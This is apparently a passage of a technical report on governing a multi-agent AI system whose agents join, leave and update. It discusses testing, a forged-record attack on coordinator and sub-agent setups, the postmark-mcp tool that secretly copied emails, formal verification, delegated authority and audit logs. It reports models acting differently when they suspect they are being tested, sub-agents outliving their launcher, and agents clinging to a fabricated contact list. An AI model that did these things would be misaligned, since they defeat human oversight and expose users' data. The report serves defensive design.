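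Several experiments indicate how much checking can matter. In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams in which a coordinator or other agents checked the results made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams without such checks made 4.6% more. Jen-Tse Huang and colleagues (2025) put deliberately faulty agents into teams with different structures. According to the summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), performance dropped by 5.5% in a hierarchical team and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Adding an agent that inspected messages, or letting agents challenge one another, recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. These experiments added checks rather than removing them, so they are only indirect evidence about day 60.

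Researchers have also tested what happens when agents drop out. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes tests that interrupt selected agents in the middle of a task, affecting from 20% to 60% of agents. The idea comes from Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that randomly shuts down parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests with unavailable agents, delayed answers and corrupted results, to measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

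Such tests are a good model of a crash, where a call fails and the coordinator receives an error. But when an agent is removed from the registry, no call fails, because the coordinator reads a shorter list and plans with the agents that are left. The insurer can make the loss visible by having the payment service refuse any transfer without a record from the policy checker. Payments would then stop on day 60, which would annoy customers but force somebody to decide who will check cover from then on.

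Removing an agent also has to stop whatever it started. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unsupervised after the agent that launched them has shut down. They recommend passing a shutdown signal down to every sub-agent and having agents expire after a set time in case the signal fails.

### What makes an updated agent the same agent

On day 45 a new fraud scorer takes over the old one's name and address. Whether it counts as "the same agent" depends on who is asking. An investigator looking for the responsible party needs to know whether the owner has changed, while a tester needs to know whether anything that affects behaviour has changed, including at least the model, the prompt (the standing instructions) and the tools.

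| What changes | Who answers for the agent | Do old tests of the agent still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | the same owner | Yes, but the coordinator may now choose the agent more or less often |
| Model | the same owner | No |
| Prompt | the same owner | No |
| Tools or permissions | the same owner | No, and the agent may be able to do things it could not do before |
| Owner only | the new owner | Yes, until the new owner changes something else |

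An agent can therefore remain the same for accountability but count as new for approval. A registry that identifies agents only by name gets this backwards for testing, because it lists a renamed agent as new but doesn't register a change when an agent keeps its name and gets a new model.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, show how much can depend on the sub-agent's model alone. They used two commercial coding systems, Claude Code and Codex, in which a coordinator can send sub-agents to read files. The coordinator had to answer questions from files that included a forged record. When the sub-agent ran on the same model as the coordinator, the system gave the forged answer in 0 of 180 trials in Claude Code and 1 of 180 in Codex. With a cheaper model as the sub-agent, it did so in 20 trials in Claude Code and 44 in Codex. Without the forged record, delegating to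 the cheaper model caused no errors.

That last result is a reason not to rely on ordinary cases alone when retesting an updated agent. For example, an insurer that moved its fraud scorer to a cheaper model and reran a batch of honest claims might find no difference, even if the new model were worse at detecting fraud.

The title somewhat overstates the result. The cheaper models working alone failed in 22 and 58 trials, close to the figures for the whole system. But with another kind of forgery, the cheaper model alone failed 136 times, while Claude Code with the cheaper sub-agent failed 75 times, so the coordinator caught a good part of the errors. With some forgeries, the coordinator often failed even when it read the files itself, and the swap made little difference. The attack did not work in a code repository, where the coordinator could easily check the original.

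Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern without any forgeries. In a preliminary test on web research, coordinator-led teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. The sub-agents' strength seemed to matter more than the coordinator's.

An agent that keeps a memory between tasks can also change without being updated, because what it stored earlier affects what it does later. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents' names, models and owners stayed the same throughout. A test result for an agent with a memory therefore applies to the agent together with what it had stored at the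 time.

### A silent update: postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that sends emails for other companies' software. On 15 September 2025 a developer with no connection to it uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let AI assistants send emails through Postmark. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's own project of the same name.

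The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's address. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had not developed or authorised the package.

The tool's name, description and visible function stayed the same, and it still sent emails when an assistant asked it to. The security company Koi noticed the change because its automated scanner, which compares how versions of a package behave, flagged the new one. Its researchers then read the code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record in a database of software vulnerabilities, dates from 26 September, nine days after the release. By then the emails copied to the developer could have included invoices, password resets and internal memos. The developer deleted the package from npm after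 Koi got in touch, but copies that people had already installed went on forwarding emails.

It is uncertain how widely the package was used. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, but The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Postmark describes the attacker as building trust over 15 versions. By the dates in The Hacker News, those versions were released over two days, so a long list of earlier versions is weak evidence of a track record.

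Postmark-mcp was a tool, not an agent, but the insurer would face the same problem with either. An approval based on version 1.0.15 would have been correct, since that version was clean. A test that only checked whether emails arrived would also have passed version 1.0.16. To detect the change, someone had to look at the code or at where the data went.

### What formal verification can and cannot settle

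Tests sample a system's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system to prove that a property holds in every possible run. Most formal verification methods require a fixed number of agents. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) examines systems whose agents can join and leave during a run.

In their model, every agent is a copy of one template. The template lists the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the rule for moving to the next state. An environment, which has its own states and actions, represents everything else. In one example, the agents are trains and the environment is a signal controller. The property to prove might be that two trains are never in the tunnel at once, however many trains there are. The verification problem is to decide, for any such system and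 any property written in a certain logical language, whether the property holds.

Kouvaros and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proof uses a theoretical computer called a lossy counter machine, which has a finite set of instructions and a few whole-number counters that can lose value at any moment. An open multi-agent system can imitate this machine. The environment records the current instruction, and the number of agents in a given state represents the value of a counter. To increase a counter, the environment activates an unused agent or waits for one to join. When an agent leaves, the counter loses value.

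"The machine always stops, whatever state it starts in" then becomes a property of the multi-agent system, so an algorithm that could verify every open system could also decide whether any given lossy counter machine always stops. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can decide this, so no algorithm can verify every open system.

The paper also contains positive results. The problem is decidable for what Kouvaros and colleagues call collective systems, where an agent's next state depends on which actions took place but not on who performed them or how many did. In symbols, the transition rule $t$ satisfies

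$$t(l, a, X \cup \{a\}, a_E) = t(l, a, X, a_E),$$

where $l$ is the agent's state, $a$ its action, $X$ the set of actions by the other agents and $a_E$ the environment's action. The result is the same whether or not another agent also performs $a$. For these systems, the researchers give each agent two extra states, "not yet joined" and "left". This turns the open system into one with a fixed but unknown number of agents, for which a decision procedure already existed.

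In interleaved systems, only one kind of action takes place at a time. The problem is still undecidable for these systems, but the paper gives a partial procedure. It looks for a cutoff, a number of agents large enough to produce every behaviour that matters, and then checks all systems up to that size. The procedure does not always give an answer, but any answer it gives is correct.

The procedure found a fault in the train system, which was interleaved. A red signal should eventually turn green again, but if a train leaves the system while it is in the tunnel, the signal stays red forever. The insurer could have the same fault on day 60. A claim that is waiting for the policy checker when the checker is removed may wait indefinitely, unless somebody has written a rule for that case.

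Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all open systems, but proofs about particular systems and large classes of systems are still possible. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) had already shown that some open systems have an equivalent finite model, which software can check completely. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) restricts the problem to safety, meaning that the system never reaches a given bad state. Its method covers any number of agents built from a known set of templates, and is certain to finish if the system's rules meet a condition that software can check from how they are written. The undecidability theorem also depends on the number of agents having no upper limit, whereas the insurer has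 four or five.

A more practical obstacle is that all these methods need an exact description of what each agent does in each state. Nobody has one for a language model, and the outside firm would not share its agent's design anyway. An engineer can instead assume that an agent may at any time take any action the surrounding software allows. A proof under that assumption does not depend on the model, so it still holds after the model is updated, but it can cover only what the surrounding software enforces.

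### Limits that hold whoever joins

The best objection to the argument about approvals is that it might not matter which agents are in the system if the insurer's software enforces the right limits. Operating systems can run programs that their makers have never seen, and banks can let strangers open accounts, because both limit what any participant can do.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) develop this idea for agents in *Overlaying Governance*. They observe that nobody can fix the boundary of an agent system at design time, because agents discover and call other agents as they run. So they place authorisation outside the agents. Every agent has its own identity and can act only on authority that someone has delegated to it. It can pass on part of that authority but cannot add to it, and a delegation can carry conditions, such as a ten-second time limit. Software checks each action against the agent's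 identity and the delegated authority it holds at that moment.

If $S_0$ is what the original principal allowed and $S_i$ is what the $i$-th agent in a chain may do, the rule is

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq S_k.$$

Anything the last agent is allowed to do was therefore already in $S_0$. This is true for any agents and any chain length, so it applies to all 261 new chains on day 30 without further testing. It also prevents the confused deputy problem, provided that the payment agent uses the authority that came with the request, not its own authority. The repair-quote agent had no authority to order payments, so a request that starts with it carries none. Reid and colleagues add that agents need this check at every privileged action, especially after delays or handoffs, because someone may have withdrawn a permission during the task.

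How well a limit holds after an agent is added depends on how the limit is written. If each of $n$ agents has its own budget of $c$ for paid outside services, the total limit is $nc$, and adding a fifth agent raises it by a quarter. A single budget for the whole system does not change. Similarly, a cap on each payment does not limit the total if an agent can split one payment into several.

Barriers around data have a similar weakness. The rule "The document reader may not send data outside" is still obeyed on day 30 but protects nothing, because the repair-quote agent sends the data. The rule has to apply to the data itself, so that bank details may go only to the payment service, whichever agent asks. Reid and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which agents handle placeholders instead of the real values, so a new agent sees only placeholders too. Trusted software inserts the real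 value at the end, after checking that the recipient may have it.

| Guarantee | After a new agent joins | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap for the whole system | Holds | Paying the wrong people within the cap |
| Spending cap for each agent | Holds for each agent, but the total rises | The joint total |
| Barrier that follows the data | Holds if all data passes through it | Sensitive facts that agents put in their own words |
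| Authorisation at each step | Holds if every action passes the check | Bad decisions that are within an agent's authority |
| Accuracy of decisions | Needs new tests | |
| Absence of harmful joint effects | Needs new tests | |

The objection therefore holds for the first four rows but not the last two. In the experiment by Wang and Mannby, permissions allowed the sub-agent to read the files and the coordinator to answer, so they did not prevent the wrong answer. Likewise, the insurer's coordinator could reject every valid claim in a week without exceeding any limit. An approval can reasonably have two parts, one for enforced limits, which lasts as long as the enforcing software stays the same, and one for quality, which expires whenever the set of agents changes.

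### Version pinning, staged admission and retesting

A version pin is a setting that keeps a system on one version of a program until somebody changes it. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line of code. A pin also blocks security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions regularly. It does not protect a company whose first download is already the bad version.

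Pins work for software that a company runs itself. The repair-quote agent runs on the outside firm's computers, so the insurer can pin only the address and whatever version number the firm reports. The insurer could ask for a contract that requires notice of every change and keeps the old version available for a while. It could also check for unannounced changes by periodically sending the agent the same past claims and comparing the estimates. If an update affects 5% of claims, a set of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$). A language model's answers vary even without an update, so the insurer would need several runs to tell a real change from noise. Because this method checks only the answers, it would have missed the blind copies in postmark-mcp.

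Staged admission means a new agent gets access in steps. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as trust in the controls grows. The insurer might first run the repair-quote agent on old claims, then let it estimate current claims without using the results, then use its estimates for a tenth of claims, and finally for all of them. The second step already sends real customers' photographs to the outside firm, even though nobody uses the results, so the data barrier has to be in place before that step begins.

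A stage that handles few claims can take weeks to reveal a rare fault. A tenth of the insurer's claims is 40 a day, so if the new agent causes a serious error in one claim in a thousand, the insurer should expect the first after about 25 days. Even if this stage began on day 30, that would be day 55, ten days after the new fraud scorer changed the system again. Testing on old claims is faster, but finding no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Wang and Mannby report a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2% for a result of no failures in 180 trials. For the insurer, a 2% failure rate would affect eight of its 400 daily claims.

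Retesting all 325 chains after each change would be wasteful. A reasonable selection would include the chains the coordinator has used since the change and every chain that ends in a payment or moves customer data outside the company. Some of the test claims should be dishonest or defective, because the cheaper models did well when the files contained no forgery.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) offers a way to judge a change from partial evidence. The method describes each agent's failure rate as a range, because testers rarely know the exact figure. It then uses a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of its causes, to turn these ranges into one for the whole system. The paper applies this to a pipeline in which three agents take over the work of one and the system combines their answers. The calculation includes the possibility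 that the combining step fails.

Adding an agent can help less than expected because agents can make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong with probability $p$, their errors are independent and the majority decides, the majority is wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. With $p = 10\%$, that is 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it is still 10%. Language models fall between these two cases. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An insurer that tested one fraud scorer and then added two more could therefore not calculate the new error rate from the old test.

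### When a model recognises the test

Admission tests also assume that an agent will behave in service as it does in the test. During tests, recent models often write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Many behave no differently as a result, but if a model's behaviour does depend on this suspicion, a clean test is evidence only of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

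Reid and colleagues describe a check for such differences. Testers give the agent the same task several times, changing only one statement in its instructions, such as that this is an evaluation, that this is live production, or that nobody is monitoring. If the agent's behaviour changes with the statement, the insurer has a strong reason to keep it out. The insurer learns less if the behaviour stays the same, because a model that recognises the test from other clues may disregard a statement that the system is live.

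The effect also depends on whether the test measures skill or conduct. An agent that cannot price a slate roof still cannot do so when it recognises the test, so a poor result remains good evidence that it lacks the skill. A good result is weaker evidence of good conduct, such as not sharing customer data when it has the chance. For conduct, the insurer should rely more on enforced limits, which are the same in the test and in service.

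Making tests harder to recognise helps too. Recent real claims in their usual format work better than invented ones, whose tidy documents look different from a customer's blurred photographs. The outside firm's software could easily learn to recognise the 60 claims used to check for unannounced updates if the same ones arrived together every Monday morning, so the insurer would do better to vary them and mix them in with the day's ordinary work.

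## What logs can and cannot establish

Tests and enforced limits apply before an agent acts, so the insurer also needs a way to investigate afterwards. Suppose that on day 75 a customer complains that the firm behind the repair-quote agent has seen a doctor's letter that the customer attached to a claim on day 50. The insurer must then establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible. It will have to rely on its logs, because the policy checker that worked on the claim left the system on day 60 and inspecting the current system will not be enough.

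### The audit verdict and its five conditions

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action under investigation, $c$ is the context in which it took place, $\nu$ is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is the protection against later changes to the evidence. Each part depends on a different condition:

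- *Action recoverability*: the auditor can reconstruct every action that matters to a rule, such as a tool call, a payment or a handover to another agent. An entry showing that an agent queried a database is not enough if it omits the query and the answer.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes the phases around those actions, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals. A payment looks routine if the log omits that software blocked it the first time.
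- *Policy checkability*: software can determine from the record alone whether the system obeyed a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the auditor can follow the chain from the agent that acted back to the principal.
- *Evidence integrity*: the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the record. Without this, the other four conditions are worth little.

Suppose the claim on day 50 involved seven relevant actions. The document reader, policy checker, fraud scorer and repair-quote agent each took one action. The payment agent then attempted a transfer, which software blocked. A person approved a second attempt, and the payment agent made the transfer. The log omits the blocked attempt. It has an entry for each of the other six actions, with the time, the agent or person who acted and the data they received, but not the result.

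The insurer wants to check four rules: no completed transfer may exceed a cap, the coordinator must consult the policy checker before any payment, no outside agent may receive medical data, and none may receive bank details. The log does not show who owns each agent.

| Condition | Main measures | Result for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record | 6 of 7 |
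| | Average share of needed fields in each recorded action | 3 of 4 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record (checks, blocked attempt, approval, payment) | 3 of 4 |
| | Amount of activity in the missing phases | 1 step |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle | 2 of 4 |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain | 5 of 7 |
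| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | 0, if the log is an ordinary database table |

Nian and colleagues call a run of the system auditable if all seven measures meet thresholds its operator has set. Three other measures describe how convenient an audit is, though a slow audit can still reach a sound verdict. They are the delay before a violation can be detected, the average length of the recovered chains and the time needed to verify the record's integrity.

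The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and a log with a high score can still have a serious gap. The insurer's log contains six of the seven actions, but the missing one, the blocked transfer, may be the one an auditor most needs to know about. The scores are also hard to calculate in live operation, because nobody knows how many actions went unrecorded. The insurer could calculate them in a test where its staff know exactly what happened, or compare the log with an independent source such as its bank statement.

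### How one missing field makes a rule impossible to check

To check an insurer's rule that "no outside agent may receive medical data", an auditor needs to know which agent received what kind of data, and whether someone other than the insurer owned that agent at the time. The log for day 50 shows that the repair-quote agent received a medical letter, but not who owned the agent, so the auditor cannot say whether the insurer broke its rule.

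Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check a rule $\pi$, let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could supply them, and let $\widehat{F}(s; L)$ be the fields about step $s$ that the record $L$ contains. If some field $f$ in $F_\pi$ is missing from $\widehat{F}(s; L)$ for every step $s$ in $S_\pi$, then

$$\pi(L) = \bot,$$

which means that the rule is undecidable from this record. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$ to appear somewhere in the relevant records, and $f$ does not.

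"Undecidable" here means only that the auditor lacks a fact, and adding that fact to the record solves the problem. In the theorem on verifying open systems, the word means that no algorithm can settle every case.

Logging more events does not help if the logs still omit the same field. The insurer could record ten times as many events on day 50 and still be able to check compliance with only two of its four rules. The proposition is slightly stricter than practice requires, because on a day when no agent received medical data, the insurer obeyed the rule regardless of who owned the agents. But auditors seldom investigate such days.

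The auditor needs to find the missing owner of the particular version that received the letter, and today's registry may list a different one. Suppose the insurer later buys the repair-quote agent and runs its own version under the same name. The registry would then list it as an internal agent, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the insurer had obeyed the rule on day 50. The date alone may not identify the owner either, because the firm's version and the insurer's version could both run during the changeover.

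### What a membership record needs to contain

A membership record supplies this information. It gets a new entry whenever an agent joins, leaves or changes, and nobody overwrites the old entries. For the insurer's rules, each entry needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier, separate from the name | Distinguishes two programs that used the same name |
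| The version, with a fingerprint of the program, prompt and tools where the insurer has access to them | Identifies what was running |
| The owner, and whose computers the agent runs on | Establishes whether the agent was an outside agent |
| Permissions, by type of action and kind of data | Establishes what the agent was allowed to do |
| Start and end times | Lets the auditor find the entry that applied at a given moment |
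| A copy of the agent card | Preserves the description that the coordinator read |
| Who approved the change, and which tests they relied on | Connects the agent to an approval |
| Where the agent's own logs are, and how long they will remain there | Lets the auditor find evidence after the agent has left |

Each log entry then needs only the agent's identifier, its version and the time. For the letter on day 50, the auditor finds the matching entry in the membership record and sees that the outside firm owned this version from day 30, so the insurer broke its rule. Once the auditor knows the owner of every agent, they can use the same log to determine whether each of the four rules was followed.

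The log should record which version of the agent handled the request, not just the time. A coordinator with a stored copy of the registry may keep calling an agent for a while after its removal, so looking up the time in the membership record could give the wrong answer. If the insurer also wants to know why the coordinator chose an agent, it needs the list of agent descriptions that was in the model's context, in the same order, because the descriptions and their order both affect the choice.

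For an outside agent, the insurer can record only the version that the owner reports and has no fingerprint to check it against. The membership record needs the same protection as the log. If it is a spreadsheet that anyone can edit, changing one cell could make a violation look like compliance.

No common standard for such records exists yet. An Internet-Draft on the website of the IETF, which develops many internet standards, comes close. It proposes an append-only log of the identities and credentials issued to agents, a model of an agent's lifecycle and an append-only audit log. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, so companies have no obligation to follow this one.

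### How to detect changes to a log

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- Level 1, append-only: the system does not let users delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography connects them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one.
- Level 3, signed: a digital signature also lets outsiders check the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

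The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes completely if the text changes at all. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ the hash function, the chain is

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ means that the software joins the two texts before computing the hash. Suppose someone deletes the medical letter from entry 200. The value $h_{200}$ no longer matches, and neither does any later one, because each depends on the one before.

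However, whoever controls the whole log can make the change and then recompute every later hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), a report on an open-source logging package, describes this problem and a remedy proposed by the package's author, Brian Kuan. He suggests that an outside witness regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. If the insurer sent these to an independent auditor every hour, it could not later remove a day of records or rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch. It could still alter entries written since the last hourly report.

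A signed log still needs a witness, because an insurer that holds its own signing key can rewrite the log and sign the new version. An outsider would then find valid signatures on a false history. Even a witness cannot detect that an event was never logged, since such an event affects neither the count nor the hash.

Logs also have to be protected from the start. If the insurer begins signing its logs on day 75, after the complaint, the signatures show that nobody has changed the records since then, but not whether anyone changed them during the 25 days between the claim and the complaint.

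### Evidence from existing software

Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that searches code for security weaknesses without running it, to find out how close current systems come to meeting these conditions. In six well-known open-source agent projects, it reported 617 findings and classified 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

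None of these findings measures whether an auditor could reconstruct a run, so they are only a proxy. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a program's log can be excellent or missing whether or not its tools are safe. The number of real faults is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence category. When the researchers used a later version of the scanner on another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, automated sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. Several of the six projects are research code, which is weak evidence about commercial systems.

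The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a program from the same research group, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. If a claim involved 30 tool calls, the checks would add about a quarter of a second.

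Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an insurer handling 400 claims a day, with 30 calls per claim, would get about 144 false alarms daily. The insurer could log every call and hold only the risky ones, such as payments. Aegis is weakest on attribution, since it records which agent made each call but not the full delegation chain behind it.

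These results show that checked and signed records can be kept with acceptable overhead, but not that an auditor can use them to reach a reliable verdict. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet completed an audit of one deployed system, and that all their evidence comes from tools they built.

### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Missing logs are a common problem. Kuan told Zorz about an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan's account of the company's report, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, and reconstructing its actions by hand was impractical. Reading all 17,600 actions at one a minute would have taken about 12 days without a break.

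The text that agents produced may retain some of the missing information. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts the word probabilities of each agent's model according to a secret key that differs between agents. Readers do not notice the shift, but an auditor with the keys can measure which agent's pattern fits each stretch of text and estimate where one agent stopped and another began.

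In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, the figure fell to between 21% and 24%. Other methods scored at most about 4%, so the text still held some evidence of which agent wrote it. But an insurer could not base a serious accusation on a method that is wrong more than three times out of four. Random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well if the figure is a simple share of text, although the other methods' near-zero scores suggest a stricter measure.

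The method has to be running when the text is generated, so the outside firm would have to build it into the repair-quote agent and share the key. It also covers only authorship, so it might show that the repair-quote agent wrote a sentence in a rejection letter, but not that the agent received a medical file, and it cannot restore a field that left no trace. The tests covered accidental damage to the text, not deliberate attempts to remove the signal.

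### What A2A, MCP and OpenTelemetry record

An insurer that connects agents through common standards gets some of the necessary fields automatically. Besides each task's identifier and status, A2A has an optional context identifier that groups related tasks, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source agent infrastructure project. An agent card must include a version, but the provider's details are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Google Cloud uses a shortened card that has no provider field. A log that copied only this card would contain a version but no owner, so the insurer still could not check its rule about medical data.

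The release candidate for the current edition of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a code that stays with a request as it passes from one program to the next. An investigator can use this code to find all the related log entries, and the standard names make that easier. The same edition removes the session identifier that used to connect a client's requests to a server over the web, so an insurer that does not use trace identifiers now finds it harder to group requests.

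The Model Context Protocol's Logging feature is deprecated and has no replacement within the protocol, according to the project's documentation for Python. This has a limited effect on audits, because the feature sent "debug" and "warning" messages, which mainly help developers. Developers can instead use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

In each MCP request, the client supplies its own name and version. Agentpedia, a website for developers, advises against basing authorisation on these details. Companies can now use their existing identity systems to decide which agents may reach which data. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, considers this a real improvement but criticises MCP's lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The new trace fields fill a small part of that gap, since they standardise how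 requests carry an identifier but not what a company must record about those requests.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, which software should fill in when it has them. They have no field for the agent's owner. The provider field identifies the company behind the language model, and may be wrong if requests go through an intermediary. The server's address can hint at who runs an agent, but many companies rent computers from the same cloud provider. Recording the text of messages is optional, so a log with the usual settings would not show that the repair-quote agent received a medical letter.

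TinyFish, an AI company, points out that the conventions also lack fields for who delegated a task, whether a rule permitted a tool call and whether a person approved it. It says this is because the conventions are designed for developers looking for bugs, who rarely need to know who authorised a failed workflow.

| Standard | What it gives an auditor | What the insurer has to add |
|---|---|---|
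| A2A | Task identifier, task status, version on the agent card | A reliable owner field, a signature on every card, the other agent's internal steps |
| MCP | Client's stated name and version, common names for trace fields | A log format, proof of the client's identity |
| OpenTelemetry | Fields for the agent, its version, the model and tool calls | Owner, permission, approval, delegation chain, message contents if needed |

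The conventions for AI are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five versions, including a new name for the provider field. An auditor who searches two years of logs for one field name could therefore miss half the entries. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August.

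Several proposals would fill some of the gaps. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes platform, suggests passing along the identifiers of the agent and of the user who delegated the task. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), another Internet-Draft, defines audit log entries and permissions that cross company boundaries. Until companies agree on a standard like these, the insurer and the outside firm will each have to choose which fields to log.

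### Why logs split between companies

The insurer's log for day 50 contains the request to the repair-quote agent and the estimate it returned. Only the firm that runs the agent can record what happened in between, such as which model read the photographs and whether a subcontractor received them. A2A does not require the firm to reveal this, because the protocol treats the agent as opaque.

Records also get lost when people copy results from one system to another. If a claims handler pastes the estimate into an email, the email contains the text but not its task and trace identifiers. Nian and colleagues therefore treat split and incomplete records as normal in systems with several owners.

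The insurer and the firm can match their logs by task identifier if both store it. Under A2A, the firm's server decides which tasks the insurer can retrieve. The insurer should therefore save its own copy of each task, since it may lose access when the contract ends. A shared trace identifier can connect the steps on both sides, but only if the firm sends its records to the same place as the insurer or hands them over later.

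The companies could also exchange signed receipts with a hash of each message. If both receipts for the medical letter match, the firm cannot easily deny having received it. For the steps between messages, Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition to A2A called ResponseTrace, a structured list of the actions an agent took. This list could help the insurer find an error in an estimate, but the firm's own software writes it, so it is closer to a statement from the firm than to independent evidence.

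Each company may be unwilling to show the other its full log, because the logs contain customer data and trade secrets. Nian and colleagues list how several parties with partial records can reach a joint verdict as an open research problem. A practical substitute is for both companies to let an outside auditor read both logs. The insurer has to agree on this in the contract before day 30, because the firm has less reason to consent afterwards.

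### Records of agents that have left

Removing an agent can destroy the evidence about its past work. If the policy checker kept its log in its own storage, deleting the checker on day 60 also deletes the log. Closing its accounts and revoking its keys is sensible for security, but the insurer must keep the public key and the dates it was valid, or nobody can check the signatures on old log entries.

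The insurer should therefore copy the logs to separate storage before it removes an agent, and give the agent's entry in the membership record an end date instead of deleting it. It should also preserve an agent's records before updating it. After day 45, a customer might dispute a fraud score from day 20, and the insurer would need the old fraud scorer's prompt, settings and model version. If the vendor has withdrawn that model, the insurer can still read what the agent did but cannot rerun it.

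The firm decides what happens to the repair-quote agent's records unless the contract or the law requires otherwise. A contract can specify how long the firm keeps its logs after the agent leaves, in what format, and who may read them. Without such a clause, the insurer may lose the part of the chain it most needs soon after the agent leaves.

### Whether ordinary observability tools are enough

Many companies use observability tools, which collect and display records from running software so that engineers can find faults. Nian and colleagues say these tools generally don't record who is responsible for an action or protect the records from being changed. For example, a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but not who approved a payment.

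The reply is right about the usual settings but understates what the technology can do. OpenTelemetry lets developers add their own fields, so the insurer could use its existing tools to record the owner, the permission and the approval, and write everything to append-only storage. That might be enough for the first 29 days, while the insurer controls all the agents. From day 30, it would also have to persuade the outside firm to use the same fields with the same meanings.

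Sampling is a more serious difference. Engineers often keep only some traces to save money, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list fields that can help software choose which to keep. Sampling works well for finding common faults, since they will appear in the sample. But if the insurer kept a random 10% of its traces, it would have records for about 40 of each day's 400 claims. If a customer disputed a decision, there would be a 90% chance that the insurer had no trace of it. The insurer could sample technical details such as response times, but should record every payment, approval and transfer of customer data.

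### Privacy and storage

A complete log can itself expose the private data whose leaks it is supposed to detect. If it contains the full text of every message, the doctor's letter from day 50 is also in the log, where engineers and auditors can read it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with data protection rules that require companies to store as little personal data as possible. They mention remedies such as redaction and encryption, but do not show which of them keep a record good enough for an audit.

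The log could store a hash of the letter and a label for the kind of data, while the letter itself stays in the claims file. The label lets the auditor check the rule, and the hash later proves which document the agent received. Kuan's package similarly stores hashes with a redacted summary, and removes personal data by searching for common patterns. Such a search can find a card number but may miss a sentence about the customer recovering from surgery.

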